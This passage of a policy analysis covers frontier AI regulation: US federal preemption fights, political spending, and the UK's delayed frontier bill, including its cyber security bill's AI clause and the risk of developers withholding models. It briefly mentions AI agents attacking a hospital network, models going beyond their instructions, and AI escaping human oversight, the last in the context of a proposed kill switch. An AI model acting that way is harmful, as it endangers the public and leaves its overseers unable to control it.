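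State experiments have also been useful. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories testing different approaches, and warns that disputes over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation. The House sponsors could borrow a definition of catastrophic risk close to California's, which developers already work under. A federal law that ends the state experiments should at least be better than the laws they have produced.

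Timing is another difficulty, because the FRONTIER Act gives large developers at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. If the Act overrode state law immediately, developers could stop following California's framework rules months before they had to follow federal ones. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty applied.

ARI accepts an override only if it is narrow and conditional. Another compromise would set a federal minimum and let states go further, as many environmental laws do. This would suit supporters of state law but give developers little of the uniformity they want. American law on car emissions is an intermediate model. California may ask for permission to set stricter limits, and other states may copy California's limits but not set their own. Carmakers then face at most two sets of rules. The arrangement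 depends on the federal government giving permission, and presidents have disagreed sharply about whether to do so.

### What political money bought

Leading the Future, the fund that targeted Alex Bores in New York, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It is a super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates, and it favours a single national framework. The main sums made public by February 2026 were:

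| Source or fund | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | One national framework, and candidates who support it |
| Meta | $65 million put into its own funds | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | $20 million given to Public First Action | Candidates who support AI safeguards |

Leading the Future and Meta together had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic gave. The comparison understates the safety side's resources, because Public First Action had other donors and groups such as ARI ran their own campaigns. All these figures predate most of the 2026 campaign.

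There is little evidence that this money changed votes in Congress. The 99 to 1 vote took place a month before Leading the Future existed. Congress has since held no final roll call on a frontier bill that researchers could compare with donations. In June, ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and her next bill had a narrower override. But unions, civil liberties groups and her Democratic colleagues had demanded the same change, so the advertisements may have made no difference.

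Research on other subjects is mixed on whether donations influence legislators' votes. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of the question in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In roughly three-quarters of cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect. Legislators' party and voters explained far more about how they voted than donations did.

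Donations may matter more before a vote. In an experiment Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices that the people attending were donors and told others only that they lived in the district. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when they expected donors. Frontier AI bills have died in committees and private negotiations, where such access could be valuable without showing up in the voting record.

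The cryptocurrency industry's example suggests that the threat of spending can matter too. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry. In June 2025, 18 Democratic senators voted for a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. Some may have feared that the industry would spend against them too, but others had supported such a law for years.

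Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, accuses technology executives of writing their own rules and funding politicians. He says in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." His argument explains weak bills better than it explains the deadlock, because most of the industry's money supported a national framework and the industry did not get one.

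### The defence bill as a shortcut

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than six decades. Leaders negotiate the final text in private, and members then usually vote on the whole package without further amendments. A member who dislikes one provision has to decide whether opposing it is worth voting against military pay and shipbuilding, so sponsors of unrelated bills try hard to attach them to the act.

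Defence bills typically carry unrelated legislation. The latest, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a water resources act, the Fix Our Forests Act and a State Department authorisation. Congress used the defence bill for 2021 to pass the National AI Initiative Act, which set up federal coordination of AI research. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of AI from that act.

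Party leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees can normally keep a provision out of the defence bill, as they did with preemption in December 2025. A disputed addition also puts the rest of the bill at risk, so opponents of the addition can present themselves as defenders of the armed forces. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, used this argument against adding export controls on AI chips. The defence bill therefore works well for provisions that leaders already accept but is a poor way to settle a dispute over state law.

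### After the midterm elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026) wrote in a letter of 19 November that they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, after victories in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas. From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and control the timetable, so Cruz and Guthrie will no longer set the agenda. Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* that new members were already preparing AI bills days after the election.

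Chris Van Hollen of Maryland made AI part of his challenge to Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that he wanted mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create. Bernie Sanders has gone much further, proposing a fund through which the government would own half of each major AI company. Trump has expressed some sympathy for public stakes in these companies, so opinion on the subject does not divide neatly by party.

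Senators also disagree about whether they need a new committee. Ben Ray Luján called in September for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Hickenlooper took up the idea in his letter. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers and a stronger role for existing committees. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946.

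The committee's effect would depend largely on its powers. The atomic energy committee was unusually powerful because it could send bills directly to both chambers. Hickenlooper's committee would "complement" the existing ones, so they could still hold up bills. It could still help by giving senators expert staff and a reason to keep working on AI after news coverage declines. But if it gained some control over AI bills while the other committees kept theirs, bills could stall there too.

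The new Democratic majority in the Senate, with 56 seats, would need at least four Republican votes to end debate on a bill. Trump will remain president until January 2029, and if he vetoed the bill, overriding him would take at least eleven Republican senators and two-thirds of the House.

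## Why the United Kingdom's promised bill has been delayed

Labour promised binding rules for frontier AI developers before it won the general election of July 2024, but it had not introduced them by December 2026. The election gave it a majority of more than 170 in the House of Commons, so ministers cannot blame the delay on the number of people and institutions able to block a bill, as American supporters of a frontier law can. The delay came mainly from ministers' own choices, only some of which they have explained in public.

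### What ministers announced, and when

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The same sentence promised a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, and in 2025 Parliament made it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent. The deepfake promise was much easier to keep because lawyers could define the offence fairly precisely and frontier developers had little reason to fight it.

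The promise on frontier models weakened within weeks. The monarch opens each parliamentary session by reading a speech, written by ministers, on the laws they plan to pass. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". None of the about 40 bills ministers listed that day was on frontier AI.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, still planned a bill. According to the *Financial Times*, he told developers in summer 2024 that it would be short, make their existing voluntary commitments binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. In November 2024 he said publicly that the law would come in 2025.

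| Date | Event | Result for a frontier law |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Labour manifesto | Promised |
| 17 July 2024 | King's Speech | Mentioned, but no bill listed |
| November 2024 | Kyle says a law will come in 2025 | Announced |
| February 2025 | Press reports a delay until at least the summer | Postponed |
| June 2025 | Press reports a delay until the next session | Postponed, and widened to cover copyright |
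| 13 May 2026 | Second King's Speech | No frontier bill followed |
| July 2026 | Andy Burnham succeeds Keir Starmer as prime minister | Starmer's draft plans lapse |
| 19 October 2026 | Ministers table an AI clause for the cyber security bill | Partial substitute |
| 6 December 2026 | Business secretary rejects a frontier law | Refused |

Parliamentarians outside the government have introduced their own bills. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in November 2023 to create a central AI authority. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament broke up for the election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, and it lapsed again when that session ended.

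Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went much further on 8 September 2026 with a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to support it. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel introduced it under a procedure that gives a backbencher ten minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills almost never pass without the government's help. MPs use them mainly to gather supporters and make ministers state a position, and Sobel's bill did both.

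### Waiting for Washington

The first postponement is the best explained. In February 2025 the *Guardian*'s *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* reported, citing three Labour sources, that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024 but no longer expected to do so before the summer. They wanted to see what the new American government would do. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI in January, and in February Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris.

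The cause is well reported, but the sources were anonymous and ministers have not officially admitted it. The government said publicly that it was still refining its proposals.

Waiting was reasonable if the United States was about to settle on a policy that Britain could match, because most of the companies that a British law would cover are American, and complying with two similar sets of duties costs them less than complying with two different ones. But the British government had no way of knowing when the United States would settle on a policy. Congress did not pass a law on the most capable AI models in 2025 or 2026, and the administration changed its approach several times. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House warned members of the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in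 2027, to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules.

### The copyright dispute

Frontier models are trained on vast amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. British law lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission only if the research is non-commercial. A commercial developer training a model in Britain has to own the material, get a licence for it or use works that are out of copyright.

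In December 2024 the government proposed to let commercial developers copy works unless the owner had opted out. Publishers, musicians and film-makers objected that owners could not realistically opt out for every copy of their work online, and that developers would get for free what they should pay for. Developers replied that they would train their models in countries with looser rules. Among respondents to the government's online questionnaire, 88 per cent wanted licences to be compulsory in all cases and 3 per cent supported the proposal. Because respondents chose to take part, these figures are weak evidence of public opinion, but they do show how well organised the opposition was.

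The copyright dispute then delayed a different law, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt mainly with matters like digital identity checks and the sharing of customer data. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, proposed an amendment to make AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The government has no majority in the Lords, and peers voted for versions of her amendment several times in the spring of 2025. The Commons removed it each time. The bill passed in June without the disclosure duty, but it required ministers to report on copyright and AI within nine months.

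That month the *Guardian*'s *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* reported that Kyle now wanted one bill to cover both safety and copyright, and that the bill would have to wait for the next parliamentary session. A year earlier, he had planned a short bill. Ministers more or less knew what they wanted on safety, but the new plan tied it to copyright, on which they were undecided.

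Suppose that ministers had an 80 per cent chance of settling the duties for frontier models in time for a given session, and a 40 per cent chance of settling copyright. If the two were independent, then:

chance that a combined bill is ready = 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 per cent

The figures are invented, but any combined bill is less likely to be ready than the easier of its two parts would be on its own. In March 2026, when the report on copyright was due, ministers said they no longer had a preferred option, having dropped the opt-out without choosing a replacement.

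It is well documented that ministers combined the two subjects. The claim that this caused the later delay is an inference, but a fairly strong one, because half of the planned bill had no agreed content. A narrower bill might have had the same problem, because peers can propose any amendment relevant to a bill's subject, and a bill on AI would have given them another opportunity to add the disclosure duty.

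Adding subjects to a bill helped in South Korea, where legislators who disliked the safety duties wanted the support for industry. The EU put copyright and safety duties in the same chapter of the AI Act without much difficulty, but it had already settled the main copyright question by adopting an opt-out in a 2019 directive. Most artists had not yet heard of generative AI at that time. Britain left the EU before it had to implement the directive and chose not to, so it was still trying to decide the question in 2025.

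### Time in Parliament

A lack of parliamentary time, which governments often cite when a bill is delayed, may explain part of the delay. Ministers had about 40 other bills to pass, and their first session lasted almost 22 months, which left a long gap between the two King's Speeches setting out their programme. But a government can introduce a bill that was not in a King's Speech, and it largely controls the Commons timetable.

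The cyber security bill gives some idea of how much time a bill of this kind needs. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), MPs debated the bill in the main chamber on 6 January 2026 and again on 16 June, and a small committee went through the details in February. The bill used two days in the chamber but spent far longer waiting, including 16 weeks between the end of the committee's work and the second debate.

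A short frontier bill would probably also have needed about two days of parliamentary time. A government that really wanted the bill could easily have found two days in more than two years, so lack of time is a weak explanation by itself. The delay is better explained by priorities, because bills that were ready went first while ministers had not agreed on the content of this one. No minister has given a shortage of time as the main reason.

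### Growth and investment

Starmer's government had made economic growth its main aim and hoped AI would supply much of it. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which made 50 recommendations on data centres, skills and AI in public services. The plan also called for reforming the copyright rules on data mining. That September, during President Trump's state visit, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain.

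The government pursued this investment openly, but there is less evidence that it delayed the bill to attract it. Most of that evidence comes from the same *Guardian* report of February 2025, whose sources said ministers worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The rest is inferred from the sequence of events. The hoped-for benefits were also not very secure, because in December 2025 the United States suspended the technology agreement that accompanied the investments, over trade disputes that had little to do with frontier safety.

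Much of the promised investment was for data centres and offices. Britain's appeal to data centre builders depends on electricity, planning permission and customers. Requiring a few developers to test their models would hardly change any of these. The worry that a bill would deter investment makes more sense for frontier developers, which might release models in Britain later or keep research jobs elsewhere.

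Two of those developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since urged British legislators to regulate AI. They did so at the parliamentary hearing of 13 October 2026, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), which summarises a report by *Wired*. OpenAI had made a more specific request to Congress a month earlier. It covered testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before a model's release, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). If OpenAI accepted the same duties in Britain, it would be accepting more than Kyle's short bill was meant to contain.

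Two of the most important AI developers have asked for a law, which makes it harder to argue that a law would drive developers away. Ministers should not rely too heavily on this support, because a company can sincerely favour regulation in general and still oppose the bill that a legislature drafts, as OpenAI did with California's SB 1047 in 2024.

### Doubt about what to regulate

Starmer said in January 2025 that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". A month later, the *Guardian*'s sources said there were still no firm proposals for the bill. This doubt about how to regulate AI continued after Starmer left office.

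When Kanishka Narayan, Burnham's AI minister, described his priorities at the Labour conference in September 2026, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just warned that many people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ahmed reports that Narayan took such warnings seriously but was "much more focused" on the steady growth in cyber risk. He was also concerned about AI helping with biological and chemical weapons and about models going beyond their instructions. He thought several large logical steps separated these risks from human extinction.

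Each of these risks would need a different kind of law. For cyberattacks, a government might mainly want hospitals and power companies to defend themselves better. For weapons, it would want developers to test their models for dangerous knowledge and restrict access. For loss of control, it would need to inspect companies' work before release, since a model can misbehave during training. Breese adds that legislators also have to weigh future catastrophes against harm that AI is already doing, for example to mental health.

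But this uncertainty is a better reason for a flexible law than for no law. Parliament could have given AISI a right of access and required companies to report serious incidents, both of which would have helped the government learn which risks matter most. Ministers could then have added detailed duties by secondary legislation, as they were willing to do for cyber security.

### The AI minister's positions in autumn 2026

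Narayan's statements changed over about two weeks. He told the Labour conference that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". He also said there that he would not introduce a bill for its own sake, because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. His reasons, according to Breese, were that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

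The legal reason is mostly wrong. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed works risks a civil lawsuit from their owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. A company with enough licences could train any model it liked. The rule also has little effect on models trained abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any training had taken place in Britain.

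These two obstacles were also a poor substitute for a safety law because the government had spent the previous two years trying to remove them. Its copyright proposal of December 2024 would have made it much easier to train frontier models legally in Britain, and its action plan included a goal of increasing the country's publicly owned AI computing power twentyfold by 2030.

On 12 October Narayan sounded more willing to legislate. In a speech at Imperial College London, he said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and added that the government would not "look to law alone" (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). A minister can consistently reject a symbolic bill and support a useful one, but Narayan did not say what would make a law necessary, which left him free to take either position later.

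His main argument in the speech was historical. Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them, and the real change came in 1833 with a factory inspectorate of just four people. This is a good argument for building up AISI, but a weaker one for doing so without a statute. The 1833 inspectors worked under an act that let them enter a mill without the owner's consent, whereas AISI's scientists still need AI companies to invite them in.

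The measures Narayan announced the same day were mostly practical. He told Parliament in a written statement that two pilot schemes had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and that the government would extend the work. Officials were drawing up plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. An AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, would oversee the wider programme and report to the prime minister. The government was also considering how the cyber security bill could cover AI, including "near misses" and loss of control.

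Narayan had left open the possibility of a frontier law. Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds then ruled one out on 6 December, saying that Britain might lose access to the best models if it passed one (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

### How AI got into the cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill started with a deliberately narrow scope, which a minister described to MPs in January 2026 as "tight" because it concentrated on essential services whose failure could threaten lives (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*). The bill updates 2018 regulations on services such as energy, transport, health and water. A minister told the Lords in July that it also covers large data centres, companies that run other organisations' IT, and companies that control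 large flows of electricity to smart appliances (debate on Westminster Brief).

With no AI bill to amend, people who wanted AI rules tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman, proposed that incident reports should state whether the incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026)). In June, Sobel proposed "last-resort" powers for ministers to shut down data centres during an AI emergency. Computer Weekly calls this a "kill switch" and reports that the campaign group ControlAI backed it. Sobel's amendment would also have required reports on the causes of such emergencies, including AI that escapes human oversight (UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the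 problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers called for similar emergency powers in September.

The government tabled its own clause on 19 October, a week after Narayan had told Parliament that it was considering the subject.

### What the clause would do

According to the official account reported by Telecompaper, the clause is only a way to learn from AI cyber security incidents. But Smith, a critic of the clause, says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and impose sanctions on those that refused.

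The two descriptions may be of the same power. An official investigating why an AI agent broke into a hospital's network may well need to examine the agent and make its developer repeat some tests. The descriptions differ in how often ministers would use the power and against whom, and most of that would depend on the secondary legislation that the government has promised after consulting industry. Until ministers make those rules, a developer would have little to comply with. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that many of the bill's other reforms also need secondary legislation before they take effect.

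It is just as unclear whether developers fall under the rest of the bill, which has no category for them. Smith argues that they could be covered as "critical suppliers", a label regulators can give to companies that essential services depend on. In her example, if an energy company uses an AI model or builds on one whose weights are public, the bill would cover both the model and its developer.

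As introduced, the bill sets four conditions for designating a critical supplier. The company must supply goods or services directly to a regulated organisation, and it must rely on network and information systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must be able to disrupt the essential or digital service, and the disruption must be likely to significantly affect the economy or daily life.

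| Situation | Could a regulator designate the model's developer? |
|---|---|
| A power company buys access to a model from its developer and uses it to run the grid | Probably |
| A hospital buys software from a company that uses the developer's model | Doubtful, because the developer supplies the software company |
| A water company downloads a model with public weights | Doubtful, because the developer may supply no service and its own systems are not involved |
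| A developer's agent attacks a hospital that is not its customer | No, because the developer supplies nothing to the hospital |

Under these conditions, Smith is right about some developers but probably too confident about open models. The case in the last row matters most for safety because it resembles the break-in at Hugging Face and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Designation protects a service when something it depends on fails, but it was not designed for a developer whose agent attacks an unrelated third party. Only the new clause could cover that case, if the regulations made under it are broad enough.

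A developer that did become a critical supplier would face serious penalties. As introduced, the bill allows fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the worst breaches. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion:

0.04 × £10 billion = £400 million

The EU could fine the same developer up to £300 million. Britain could fine it for poor cyber security or for failing to report an incident, whereas the EU can also fine it for failing to assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

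### Speed against scope and scrutiny

Adding rules to a bill already under consideration saves a great deal of time, as the EU found in 2023. If ministers announced a separate frontier AI bill in December 2026 and it moved at the cyber security bill's pace, it would reach Parliament in April 2028 and still be in the Lords in March 2029, a few months before the next general election is due. A short bill with strong support could move much faster, but the promised bill has had neither a text nor strong support.

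The clause saves less time than it appears to, because it mostly creates powers to make regulations. The government still has to consult on the regulations, draft them and put them to a vote, and it has not published dates for these steps.

The drawback is that the law would be narrow. The clause concerns cyber security, so it would not require developers to show that a model is safe before release, control how they use it internally or restrict the help it gives with biological weapons. Most of the ten gaps the Commons committee identified would remain. The government could still argue that cyberattacks are the most immediate danger and the one British officials know most about. Cyber security is a reasonable place to start, provided ministers do not then treat the matter as finished.

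The greater worry is a lack of scrutiny. The government tabled the AI clause 341 days after introducing the bill, when MPs had already finished their detailed work on it. The Lords committees that check bills for constitutional problems and excessive ministerial powers had reported on 1 July and 21 July. Smith expected the only real opportunity to examine the clause to be Monday 26 October, seven days after it appeared. The Commons can vote on the Lords' changes, but usually does so in one short debate. The bill appears not to have received Royal Assent by early December.

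Parliament would also have little control over the regulations. It can approve or reject secondary legislation but normally cannot amend it, and the Commons last rejected regulations in 1979. Peers were already uneasy about the powers in the bill. In September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, responded to the powers committee's report by proposing to remove a power that would let ministers change part of the act by regulation (UK Parliament). The AI clause gives ministers power over a broader subject than that one and leaves less time for anyone to object.

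A week of debate may be enough for a power to investigate incidents, which most people would expect a government to have, but it is not enough for a power to decide which foreign companies must test their models and how. Ministers could reduce the problem by publishing draft regulations before the Commons votes, as governments sometimes do with controversial bills, so that MPs know which power they are approving.

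## Whether one country can regulate models built abroad

Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds ruled out a British frontier law, citing the risk of losing the best models. The same argument would apply equally to Canada, Australia and most other countries that buy their AI from abroad. Its strength depends on how developers respond when a country regulates them and how much that country's customers are worth to them.

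### The access argument

On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for independent testing to become an established part of developing advanced AI, as safety assessment is in aviation and medicine (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). She wanted outside researchers to get access to models before release, including open-weight models, whose weights are public. Reynolds responded the next day that such testing should not become a legal duty (Constantin, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, 2026).

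His argument has four premises:

1. American and Chinese companies build the best models.
2. If Britain alone puts legal duties on these companies, they may withhold their models from Britain.
3. Britain needs the models, partly to defend itself against other people's use of AI.
4. Losing the models would do more harm than the law would prevent.

If all four are true, Britain should not impose such duties alone.

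Reynolds also argued that Britain could not slow a race between the United States and China. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law. That is surely true, but it is a reply to people who want to stop AI development, and Metreweli had asked for testing. Even if a testing law did nothing to slow the race, the British government could use it to find out what a model can do before British hospitals start using it.

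Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Governments routinely do this with foreign cars and medicines. Parliament cannot force a laboratory in San Francisco to admit inspectors, but it can ban the company from selling a model in Britain until it does. California similarly regulated pig farms in other states by controlling what its own shops could sell. Byrne is therefore right that Parliament has the legal power, but Reynolds doubts that Britain could bear the consequences of using it, because a developer might prefer to leave.

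The premise about where the models come from is the least controversial. Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British law could reach some frontier research directly, but DeepMind's American owner could move that work abroad.

### How often developers have withheld models

The most systematic evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared availability in the EU and Britain with that in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay or non-release.

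| Finding | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the model then ranked most capable | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

The researchers found 68 cases in all and tentatively attributed 56 of them, or 82 per cent, mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. If regulation had the same share in Britain as in the whole sample, it would account for delays to this proportion of British releases:

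0.07 × 0.82 = about 6 per cent

The true figure may be lower, because the researchers found greater regulatory barriers in the EU.

The regulation in question was mostly data protection law, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Britain and the EU have similar data protection statutes, so the wording of the law cannot explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI suggests that EU authorities enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they applied to language models. A British government could therefore do a lot to keep a frontier law from causing similar delays by publishing clear guidance early.

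Smith cites the 7 per cent figure as evidence that regulation "is already delaying" British access. But that figure covers eight years, and delays became less common over time. The researchers found no publicly released model that reached Britain or the EU late in the first five months of 2026.

The study also provides little evidence about frontier laws. Euronews (2026) lists the AI Act among the reasons most often cited when Europeans get AI tools late, but the researchers found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any model. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the delays to the GDPR instead. The finding about the Act is limited because its duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten months of the study period, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone. The method also counts a minor update as much as a flagship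 model and draws on public explanations, which often come from companies that would like the rules changed.

Individual cases show more clearly what happens after a company withholds a product. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, added privacy notices and an age check, and restored the service after about four weeks. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) called OpenAI's video generator, Sora, the latest casualty of European and British rules. OpenAI released Sora in both markets at the end of February, less than three months after its American launch.

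Some withdrawals last longer. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 rather than pay publishers under a new law, and was still blocking it two years later. Apple stopped offering British users its strongest encryption for cloud backups in February 2025, after the government reportedly demanded access to them. Both companies dropped one feature and kept offering their other services. A frontier developer could similarly keep selling its older models in Britain and hold back the newest.

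Officials also fear that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models, according to a *Guardian* report cited by Constantin. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has no power to demand this access. It temporarily lost access in September 2026, even though Britain had no frontier law. A statutory right to access would help with models that developers want to sell in Britain. Reynolds has a strong case about models like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations. A statutory right would do little to secure access to them, because a company loses nothing by being barred from a market it has not entered.

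### The Brussels effect in a large and a medium market

The EU has often regulated foreign companies without driving them away. Companies that must meet a strict EU rule often follow it everywhere, because running two versions of a product costs more. Once they have paid to comply, they may lobby their own governments to impose the rule on their competitors. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that it depends on five conditions.

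| Condition | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | About 450 million people | About 69 million people |
| Capacity to regulate | Legal powers and fines, but a small evaluation unit | More than 100 specialists at AISI, but no legal powers |
| Strict rules | Duties to evaluate models and reduce risks | No frontier law |
| Targets that cannot escape by moving | Yes, for sales to residents | Yes, for sales to residents |
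| A product that is expensive to split by market | Yes for training, no for release dates | Yes for training, no for release dates |

The EU meets most of these conditions for frontier models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He took this back within days, and OpenAI later signed the code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code but did not leave Europe.

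Britain is weaker on market size, since its economy is about a fifth as large as the EU's. This makes the last condition a problem, because a developer can hardly train a separate model for Britain but can quite easily block British users. If a rule required changes to the model itself, a developer might make them for everyone to keep a large market, but might leave a medium-sized one. The risk of developers leaving Britain would therefore be greatest with duties that affected training. It would be much lower with a duty to give AISI test results that the developer already has, or to report incidents affecting people in Britain.

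A duty to test before release would fall between these. The developer could launch in the United States on the planned date and in Britain once AISI had finished testing. British customers would wait, perhaps for a few weeks, and customers elsewhere would barely be affected. So complete withdrawal is less likely, but Britain would not be setting a standard for other countries.

### A developer's calculation

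Suppose that a developer earns £300 million a year in a medium-sized country and keeps a fifth of it after paying to run the models. Leaving would cost it £60 million a year:

0.20 × £300 million = £60 million

Suppose also that complying with the country's frontier law would cost £80 million a year. This figure is deliberately high, as it equals AISI's entire annual funding as stated in Metreweli's speech. The developer would lose £20 million a year by staying, so it leaves.

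Now suppose that five countries of the same size legislate. The result depends on whether they agree on one set of rules.

| Arrangement | Profit at stake | Cost of complying | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country alone | £60 million | £80 million | Leave |
| Five countries with five incompatible laws | £60 million in each | £80 million in each | Leave all five |
| Five countries that accept the same tests and documents | £300 million | £80 million | Comply |
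| One country that accepts documents the developer already writes for the EU | £60 million | £10 million | Comply |

Even two countries with a shared rule would be enough, since £120 million is more than £80 million. The last row matters most for Britain because it does not require an agreement with anyone. Developers with models in the EU and California already write safety frameworks and report some incidents. A British law that accepted the same documents would add little to their costs, so it would add little to the risk of losing them. Britain has done this with medicines since January 2024, when its regulator began to rely on approvals from the United States, the EU, Japan and several other places.

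The calculation omits some reasons a developer might leave the British market. It might do so to discourage larger countries from copying Britain's law. If computing power is scarce, it can sell the capacity it saves to customers elsewhere, so leaving costs it less. Competition discourages leaving, because a company that withdraws loses its British customers to rivals and may not win them back. This probably explains why companies threaten to leave more often than they actually leave, though competition would be a weaker deterrent if all the leading developers objected to the same duty.

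### Loss against gain

A law can be worthwhile even if it carries some risk of losing the models. On a simple expected-value basis, the condition is:

harm prevented by the law > probability of losing the models × harm from losing them

If losing the models would do 20 times as much harm as the law would prevent, the law is still worth having when the chance of losing them is below 1 in 20. Reynolds relied on premises that require an estimate of that chance, but he didn't give one. "Losing access" could also mean a four-week gap like Italy's or a permanent loss, which would do very different amounts of harm.

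Even a short gap could matter in cyber security. Smith gives the example of PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70 per cent of websites use, in which somebody found a flaw in October 2026 using OpenAI's tools. If the testing duty made British defenders wait weeks for a new model that criminals abroad were already using, Britain would be less safe during that time. Parliament could deal with most of this risk by letting the National Cyber Security Centre, hospitals and power companies use a model while AISI was still testing it, but only if the developer was willing to supply them.

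A duty on AI sold in Britain would protect people from models that British companies and public services use, but not from an attacker abroad who uses the same model against them. Parliament could still make sale in Britain conditional on a developer's conduct abroad, for example by requiring it to report serious incidents in its American laboratories.

### American trade pressure

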